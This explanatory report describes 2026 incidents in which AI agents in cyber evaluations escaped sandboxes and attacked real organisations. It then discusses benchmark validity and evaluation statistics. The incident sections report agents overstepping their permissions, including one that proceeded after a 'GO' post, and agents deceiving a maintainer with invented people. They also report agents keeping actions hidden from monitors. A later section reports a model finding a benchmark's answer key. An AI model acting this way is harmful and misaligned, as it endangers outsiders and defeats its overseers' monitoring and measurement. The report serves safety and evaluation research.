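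Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. One hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO". With this many agents running, the refusal of some did not protect Hugging Face from the rest.

OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

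When one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good response to the mistake of June 27, because staff are now expected to stop when they are unsure. But less than a month after OpenAI announced the rule, the training run that reached a public chatbot on September 20 continued for hours after the alert. Either OpenAI did not class that alert as severe, or its staff missed the deadline.

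### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. In six of the runs, models had broken into the systems of three organisations, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose environments it was using.

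In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the company as real. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when Anthropic later re-ran it from points in the record of that run.

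In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It later said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. Both accounts can be true. The models behaved recklessly, but Anthropic believes the attacks would not have happened if the environments had been closed as intended.

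Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But developers run these evaluations many thousands of times, so even a failure this rare is likely to happen eventually, possibly without anyone noticing. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its earlier search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions either.

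The same contractor had built all four environments. ITPro has also traced incidents involving Meta and OpenAI to misconfigurations at Irregular. Developers hire outside testers partly for their independence, but when several developers hire the same one, a single fault can affect them all.

### AISI's open connection

AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools and would have the same access as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models made 122 runs. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

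In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

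AISI had accepted the risk of an open connection when models were weaker, and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. Containment decisions therefore need expiry dates, as safety cases do.

| Tester | How models reached outsiders | How the tester found out | Delay | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke through the barrier | Security alert | 8 days after the break-in began | July 20 |
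| Anthropic | A connection left open by mistake | Search of old records | Up to about seven months | From July 27 |
| AISI | A connection left open on purpose | Security alert | Up to three days | GitHub before the report of August 4 |

In its 2018 principles, Google promised to run tests in "constrained environments" in appropriate cases and to monitor after deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic could have claimed to meet the first part, since both thought their sandboxes were closed. Such a promise protects outsiders only if testers check that the environment can contain the particular model they are about to test. Monitoring is also needed during testing, since all these attacks came from tests rather than deployed products. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. The following month, Google dropped the words "constrained environments" from its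 principles.

### Pauses and new conditions

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra*.

The September escape led OpenAI to pause training for the second time in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted. The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

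OpenAI had used the pause to have teams of agents try to break through its own barriers. The agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between isolated tasks, and OpenAI then repaired the flaws. The exercise also helped outsiders by exposing a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Fixed versions have since come out.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that none of the ways out it had found was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. This assurance is narrow, because there could still be a route that takes effort to use, or one that the monitors would detect but staff would not close in time.

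On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations and then the external ones by the end of August. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by August 31, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

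*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes new conditions that outside organisations must accept to test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Tests run in a sandbox that has no internet access by default, and testers confirm this before every evaluation. They first let the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. During the evaluation, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

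Testers also have to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the first instruction still applies, but a model that was told it has no access has a reason to think that the websites it finds are fake.

Another condition is that every task must have a solution. Impossible tasks played a part in the incidents at all three organisations, because an agent with no permitted way to succeed tends to look for a forbidden one. AISI warns that this doesn't fully explain the incidents, since some of its agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The condition also restricts testers, who need very hard tasks to find the limits of the best models. When a task is to discover an unknown flaw, nobody may know in advance whether one exists. OpenAI rewards models in training for recognising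 a broken or impossible task and stopping. If that works, testers can keep some tasks that may be impossible without pushing agents towards other people's computers.

### Realism against isolation

For measurement purposes, AISI had a sound reason to connect its test to the internet. A model that can't look up a manual or download a tool will probably do worse than it would for a criminal, so a sealed test can make it look less dangerous than it is. A sealed test also has to imitate whatever it shuts out, and a model may notice the imitation.

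Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic can't tell how often they would misbehave on the real internet, and it can't responsibly connect them to find out.

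Isolation weakens tests of ability less than tests of conduct, because a successful break-in shows skill even if the model suspects that the target is a copy. Testers can also put software, manuals and saved web pages inside the sandbox, so the model loses less by being offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this building "an offline world".

AISI is building controls that restrict which parts of the internet an agent can reach in tests that need a connection, and its staff will have to justify access each time. Anthropic wants to establish before such tests whether testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Checking this first is right, but the choice of monitor matters. When Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the past incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the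 environment as simulated. AISI's alert came from network traffic, which showed data leaving the system regardless of the agent's reasoning about its environment.

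## Whether a test measures what it claims to

A sealed sandbox keeps a test from hurting anyone, but testers can still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. *Validity* is how well a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. A test can fall short in several ways, so researchers split validity into separate requirements.

### Four requirements

*Construct validity* means that a score reflects the property the test is supposed to measure. In March 2026, Anthropic described a failure of construct validity when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models do research on the web. As Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, the model noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore reflected skill at finding answer keys as well as skill at research. The case is complicated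 because the two skills overlap, and a model worse at research would not have found the key.

*Internal validity* means that the result is not an artefact of the set-up. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models repair real faults in public software. In the original version, some checks on a repair could fail because of the testers' operating system or their version of the Python programming language, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A model could therefore lose points for a correct repair.

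A test has *external validity* if its result holds in real use. AISI found that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. A sycophancy test made up entirely of questions would therefore be a poor guide to how the model treats someone who states an opinion. Evaluation awareness also threatens external validity.

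*Reproducibility* means that other people get the same result when they repeat the test. OpenAI's text-prediction scores don't yet meet this requirement because outsiders can't recalculate them.

The last three requirements are also standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Developers who sign the code agree to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour". Results have internal validity if they are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from flaws of method. They have external validity if they are good enough to serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Reproducibility is "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation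 results" with the same data, code and conditions. The standards apply to the full assessment before a release, but not to lighter tests during development, such as automated ones.

Construct validity isn't on the Code's list. External validity partly makes up for the omission, because a test of the wrong property usually predicts real behaviour badly. But a virology quiz can be accurate and repeatable, and can predict how well a model answers virology questions in any setting, without measuring whether the model would help a beginner in a laboratory. Someone still has to name the property the quiz is meant to measure and argue that it does so.

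It is hard to show that a test measures what it claims to, because nobody can measure an ability such as "hacking skill" directly, as they can a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two checks from psychology. Different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

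In the simplest mathematical version, each score is a hidden ability multiplied by a weight, plus an error specific to that test. Suppose two hacking benchmarks have weights of 0.9 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the score depends on the ability alone. If their errors are unrelated, their scores should correlate at about 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). If a general knowledge quiz also correlates at 0.7 with both, the hacking benchmarks may mostly be measuring how capable a model is overall. This is a real possibility with language models, since a model that beats another at one task often beats it at most others.

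### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model, GPT-4o mini, discarded those that looked irrelevant, leaving 522. Then 29 experts checked these by hand and kept 445.

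The experts answered a fixed set of questions about each article, covering what its authors wanted to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they claimed. For 46 articles, a second expert answered the questions independently. Agreement between the two was only moderate, averaging 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The percentages below are therefore approximate.

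Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent defined what they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. That leaves about 41 percent of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) with a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks often used contested definitions, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Two developers could both report good harmlessness scores but have measured different things.

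Around 39 percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on material chosen because it was already available, such as existing exams. Students take AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on them doesn't predict how well it performs with larger numbers, where language models do worse. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete tasks from real life.

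Only 16.0 percent of the articles used a statistical test or estimated uncertainty when comparing results. From the rest, a reader can't tell whether one model's small lead over another is more than luck. About half (53.4 percent) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

The review covers published conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many safety tests. These may be better or worse, but outsiders usually know less about how companies built them, so weaknesses of this kind would be harder to find.

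### Faults in the tasks

A well-defined benchmark can still contain tasks that don't work. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, an improved selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, each reviewed by three engineers. The model gets a program's code and a description of a fault, and its repair must pass hidden tests. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

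OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the hidden tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the model had not been asked to do. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. A further 5.1 percent had other faults.

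The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model had trouble with them. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. The true share is probably higher, since a problem that models usually pass can also be faulty if its tests accept repairs that don't work, and an audit of failures will rarely find such problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were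 broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Before the audit, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, only 70 percent are sound, so at least 10 percent of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the best model passed. It may have passed some because their tests accept an incomplete repair, and others by guessing or remembering a requirement it hadn't been given. Either way, those passes don't show the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

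Tests written by experts can also contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems and left 338 problems in the full set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said that the new version showed a significant increase in models' mathematical abilities. Some of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore probably errors in the problems or their answers.

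Most of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified make models look weaker than they are. OpenAI has an interest in finding such faults, because they excuse its models' failures. In a safety test, though, these faults are more dangerous than ones that inflate scores, since a model that scores low because of a faulty answer key may get weaker safeguards than it needs. Under the EU's Code, a developer may skip outside evaluation of a new model if, among other conditions, the model's benchmark scores are no higher than those of a model already judged safe. If a fifth of the tasks in such a benchmark are impossible, both models may score near 80 percent, and the developer won't see that the new one is more capable.

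### One model, two scores

Even when a test's tasks are sound, the score depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on the same day in September 2026.

The difference was mainly in memory. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

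TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The choice of harness therefore mattered more than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

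Many reports of Astra's release compared its score of 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol but smaller than those reports led readers to expect.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. Comparing models requires a common harness, even though it may suit one company's model better than another's. The higher score is usually the relevant one for decisions about safeguards. The EU's Code requires developers to test a model with tools and software equivalent to those it will have in use, and to draw out its abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. A developer that ships a product with retained reasoning but tests the model without it has tested a weaker system than the one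 it sells.

### Contamination and training to the test

*Contamination* means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. Like a student who has seen the exam beforehand, the model can then score higher without being more capable. Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because its problems come from public software that many developers use for training.

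To check whether models had seen the benchmark's problems in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and could change its approach between them. Because GPT-5 had been given the solutions and might have revealed them, another model checked the worst cases for leaks. All three models could reproduce the original programmers' repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification code.

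Contamination also explains how a model can pass a broken task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software's developers had added such a setting around that version.

How memorisation affects safety depends on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may restrict it more than necessary. If the model has instead memorised the right responses to a conduct test, it looks safer than it is, and nobody adds the protection it needs.

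A developer can also fit a model to a test without training the model on it. Suppose a model breaks a certain rule in 10 percent of real situations, and the developer has a test with 30 scenarios. The model has about a 4 percent chance of passing all 30 (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The developer makes a small change and tests again, and repeats this until a version passes. If none of the changes has any effect, every version still breaks the rule in 10 percent of real situations, but there is about a 58 percent chance that at least one of 20 versions will get a perfect score (1 − 0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.58).

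In practice the changes do have an effect, which can make the problem worse, because an engineer who knows the scenarios will tend to find changes that help with those particular scenarios. Bean and colleagues describe the same process across the field. When a benchmark is widely used, researchers keep the techniques that raise its scores, and their methods gradually become specialised to it.

This makes one of Astra's results harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built the test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target. Astra behaved much worse in AISI's scenarios, which could be because part of its improvement was specific to situations like those in OpenAI's test, or because AISI's scenarios were harder. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI used that test, or anything resembling it, while training Astra.

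Developers shouldn't ignore test results to avoid this problem, because they have to fix the faults they find, and a test is often their best description of a fault. They can instead use one set of tasks to improve the model and another to judge it.

### Remedies and their limits

*Held-out tasks* are tasks that testers keep back so they can test models on questions that were not in the training data. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably because the original questions had been in their training data. Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark include held-out tasks and a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. The canary works only if developers look for it and nobody has copied the questions elsewhere without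 it.

A held-out set becomes less reliable with use, because the developer learns a little about the hidden tasks each time it sees a score and then changes the model, as in the example of the 20 versions. Testing can also expose the tasks themselves, because an outside tester normally has to send them to the developer's computers. The EU's Code therefore bars developers from storing or analysing the contents of outside tests without the testers' permission.

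Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. FrontierMath was mostly unpublished, and errors in 42 percent of its problems went uncorrected until Epoch reviewed them. Tests that use secret tasks are also hard for others to reproduce. The Code lets a developer show reproducibility without publishing the tasks, either by giving its test data and code securely to the EU's AI Office or by having an independent party repeat the test. Private tasks are also expensive to write. For GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI cites as an example to follow, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers.

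Testers can also *set their hypotheses beforehand* by writing down what they will measure, which harness they will use, and what result would count as a failure. Otherwise they can choose whichever version of the result looks best. A developer that ran ARC-AGI-3 with both harnesses before deciding which one to report could change its reported score by 37 points. METR had less freedom to choose among results for GPT-5.6 Sol because it already had a usual rule for counting cheating.

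A registered test plan can turn out to be wrong. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the registered measure was less informative than an analysis the team added afterwards. Testers should be free to add analyses if they label the results as unplanned. A fixed hypothesis also doesn't help testers notice what nobody expected, such as agents setting up a message board.

*Expert baselines*, the scores of skilled people on the same tasks, make a score like 55 percent easier to interpret. They can also reveal broken tasks, because a good engineer would also have failed the test that required an unmentioned function name. Only 32.4 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review had any human comparison. One likely reason is the expense of experts' time, since a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. What a baseline shows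 also depends on who is tested. ARC Prize found that on 96 percent of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested, which compares the model with typical players rather than the best ones.

Finally, testers can *read transcripts*, the records of what a model wrote and did. Transcripts can reveal cheating, and also correct repairs that failed on a technicality. The Code lists reading them among the ways to show internal validity. But a large evaluation produces far more text than people can read, so testers increasingly have other models read it first.

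In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74 percent of the cases where the agents had assigned a fault to a category. They disagreed most over tests that are too lenient, which the engineers found in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1 percent. Lenient tests let a model pass without having done the work, and they are easy to overlook because the transcript ends in a success.

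## How many runs are enough

Even when a test measures the right thing and all its tasks work, luck affects the score. A model may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, and it might have scored higher on another set of equally good questions. Testers can use statistics to estimate how much chance alone could have changed a score.

### The standard error

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 independent questions correctly, a pass rate of 80 percent. The *standard error* is the typical distance between this score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

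A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, which here gives about 76.5 to 83.5 percent. If testers repeated the evaluation many times with new questions, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out these methods for language models, decades after other sciences began using them. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models.

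Asking each question several times improves a score's precision less than adding new questions. Repetition averages out a model's inconsistency, but not the luck of which questions the testers chose. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to every question reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and further answers can never bring the total reduction above two thirds. So asking 500 questions ten times each gives a much less precise score than asking 5,000 questions once.

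Uncertainty matters most when a score is close to a threshold. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, gives the example of a rule that treats a model as worrying once it answers 25 percent of a benchmark correctly. Few people would call a model harmless at 24.9 percent and risky at 25.1. With 500 questions, the standard error near that threshold is 1.9 points, about ten times the difference between those scores. A model that scored 22 percent would have a 95 percent interval reaching up to 25.6. A cautious developer would therefore compare the top of the interval with the threshold, which also gives it a reason to run larger tests, since they narrow the interval.

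### Questions that belong together

The formula for the standard error works only if the questions are independent, and often they aren't. When a reading test has a dozen questions about one passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller therefore recommends calculating the error from groups of related questions. For DROP, a reading test with thousands of questions on a few hundred passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

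Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school mathematics problems generated from templates. Versions of the same template share their wording but differ in details such as the numbers. A small model's score on 100 problems from 100 different templates typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems were ten versions each of ten templates, the score typically varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

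Survey researchers have a formula for this loss. With m problems from each source and a correlation of ρ between problems from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m−1)ρ. Qiu's templates had a ρ of about 0.74, so the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.74 ≈ 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. The loss is much smaller when problems from the same source have less in common. In SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

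AISI's audit of GPT-6 Astra ran each of 100 scenarios five times. If all 500 runs were independent, the 29.2 percent attack rate would have a standard error of 2.0 points. If the five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 100 independent results and the standard error would be 4.5 points. The 23-point gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance in either case.

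### Comparing two models

Testers can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same questions and looking at where their answers differ. Suppose model A gets 80 percent of 500 questions right and model B gets 76 percent. From those two scores alone, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500), or 2.6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for A's lead runs from −1 to 9 points, so B might be the better model.

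Now suppose the records show that both models got the same 360 questions right and the same 80 wrong, while A alone solved 40 and B alone solved 20. The 440 questions on which they agree don't help show which model is better. Calculating the standard error from the question-by-question differences cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions. The standard error falls to 1.5 points and the interval becomes 1 to 7 points, so the same answers now support the conclusion that A is better.

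This paired comparison requires no extra runs, and Miller recommends it wherever it is practical. But it needs the result for each question, so an outsider who has only two published averages can calculate only the wider interval.

### Ten runs

A long task that requires tools can cost hundreds of dollars per attempt, according to Luettgau and colleagues, so testers may run it only ten or twenty times. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that the usual formula for error bars is unreliable for samples this small. The formula assumes that the average result approximately follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies only for a large number of independent results.

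The problem is easiest to see at the extremes. If a model fails all 20 of its attempts, p and the standard error are both 0, so the formula implies complete certainty that the model can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated test results from known pass rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time, and intervals from smaller samples did so less often.

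An exact method finds the true rates that are compatible with the result, without using the bell curve. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would do at least that well only about 2.5 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 65 percent would do that badly or worse about as often. The 95 percent interval is therefore about 7 to 65 percent. For 6 successes in 10, it is about 26 to 88 percent. Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary.

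Those were the results of the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated network attack, and they don't establish a difference by themselves. If both checkpoints were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 runs between them, chance would split the successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. But a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible gives about a 90 percent probability that the newer checkpoint is better. That is too weak for a scientific claim of progress, but a developer deciding on safeguards would be unwise to ignore it. Testers would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 percent.

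### Failures that never appeared

In many safety tests, testers hope to see no failures. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. After 300 such trials, the failure rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 failures in a service that handles a million similar requests.

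Testers need about three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. The same arithmetic limits what accident-free miles can show about a self-driving car. If one trial fails, testers need even more trials, since one failure in 300 is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1.6 percent.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and uses related arithmetic to show which safety claims a benchmark can support. AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, is large enough to test for common failures. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 percent or 0.5 percent on such prompts. If the model passes all 520, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 percent. If the two candidate rates are instead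 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it falls only to about 44 percent. Benchmarks therefore provide the weakest evidence about the rare and catastrophic harms that safety frameworks mainly exist to prevent.

These calculations also depend on noticing every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the failure rate could still be 2 percent after 300 trials that it marks as clean, and running more trials doesn't improve the grader. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the institute's statistical method for assessing such graders.

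### Repeated tries

A user who fails can try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. If p is 5 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 40 percent in ten tries and over 99 percent in 100.

The table combines this with the rule for clean trials. The last column takes the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible.

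| Clean trials in the test | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.01% |

When an agent works unattended, testers often need to know whether it stays within its limits on every task. An agent that does so in 99.9 percent of tasks has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 independent tasks without a violation (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

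An average rate isn't enough for either calculation, because the tasks may differ. Suppose an attack succeeds 5 percent of the time on average. If it has a 5 percent chance on every request, ten tries at the same request raise that to about 40 percent. If instead it always works on one request in twenty and never on the others, ten tries leave it at 5 percent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) proposes a way to calculate uncertainty that separates an agent's own inconsistency from the differences between tasks. To use any such method, testers have to run each task more than once.

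### Hostile users and changed settings

The 3/n rule and the formula for repeated tries require trials that are independent and have the same chance of failure. They apply to real use only if the test requests resemble what the system will receive, and a hostile user deliberately sends different ones. Suppose one wording in a million defeats a filter. Testers who send random requests will probably never find it, but an attacker searches for it, learns from each refusal, and can post it online once it works. Everyone who copies it then gets through every time, even though one in a million was the correct failure rate for random requests.

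Kaur concludes that testers should look for attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones instead of merely adding prompts. For example, a red-teaming campaign might break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model being tested, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds that much, if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000. But the campaign's percentages are invented, and testers rarely have models they know to be safe or unsafe on which to measure the real ones.

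A small change of setting can also move the failure rate far outside the interval. When AISI added one sentence about forbidden networks to Astra's instructions, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (exact interval 37 to 66 percent) to 4 of 49 (8 percent). The interval accounted only for chance variation under the original instructions. A new tool, another language or a later checkpoint can have as large an effect, which the original test would not reveal.

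Evaluation awareness also breaks the assumption of independence, because a model that recognises tests may pass all three million trials for the same reason.

### Statistical models of test results

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on these problems, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. The wider interval is the right one for most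 safety claims, because people who misuse a model for crime won't limit themselves to the benchmark's questions.

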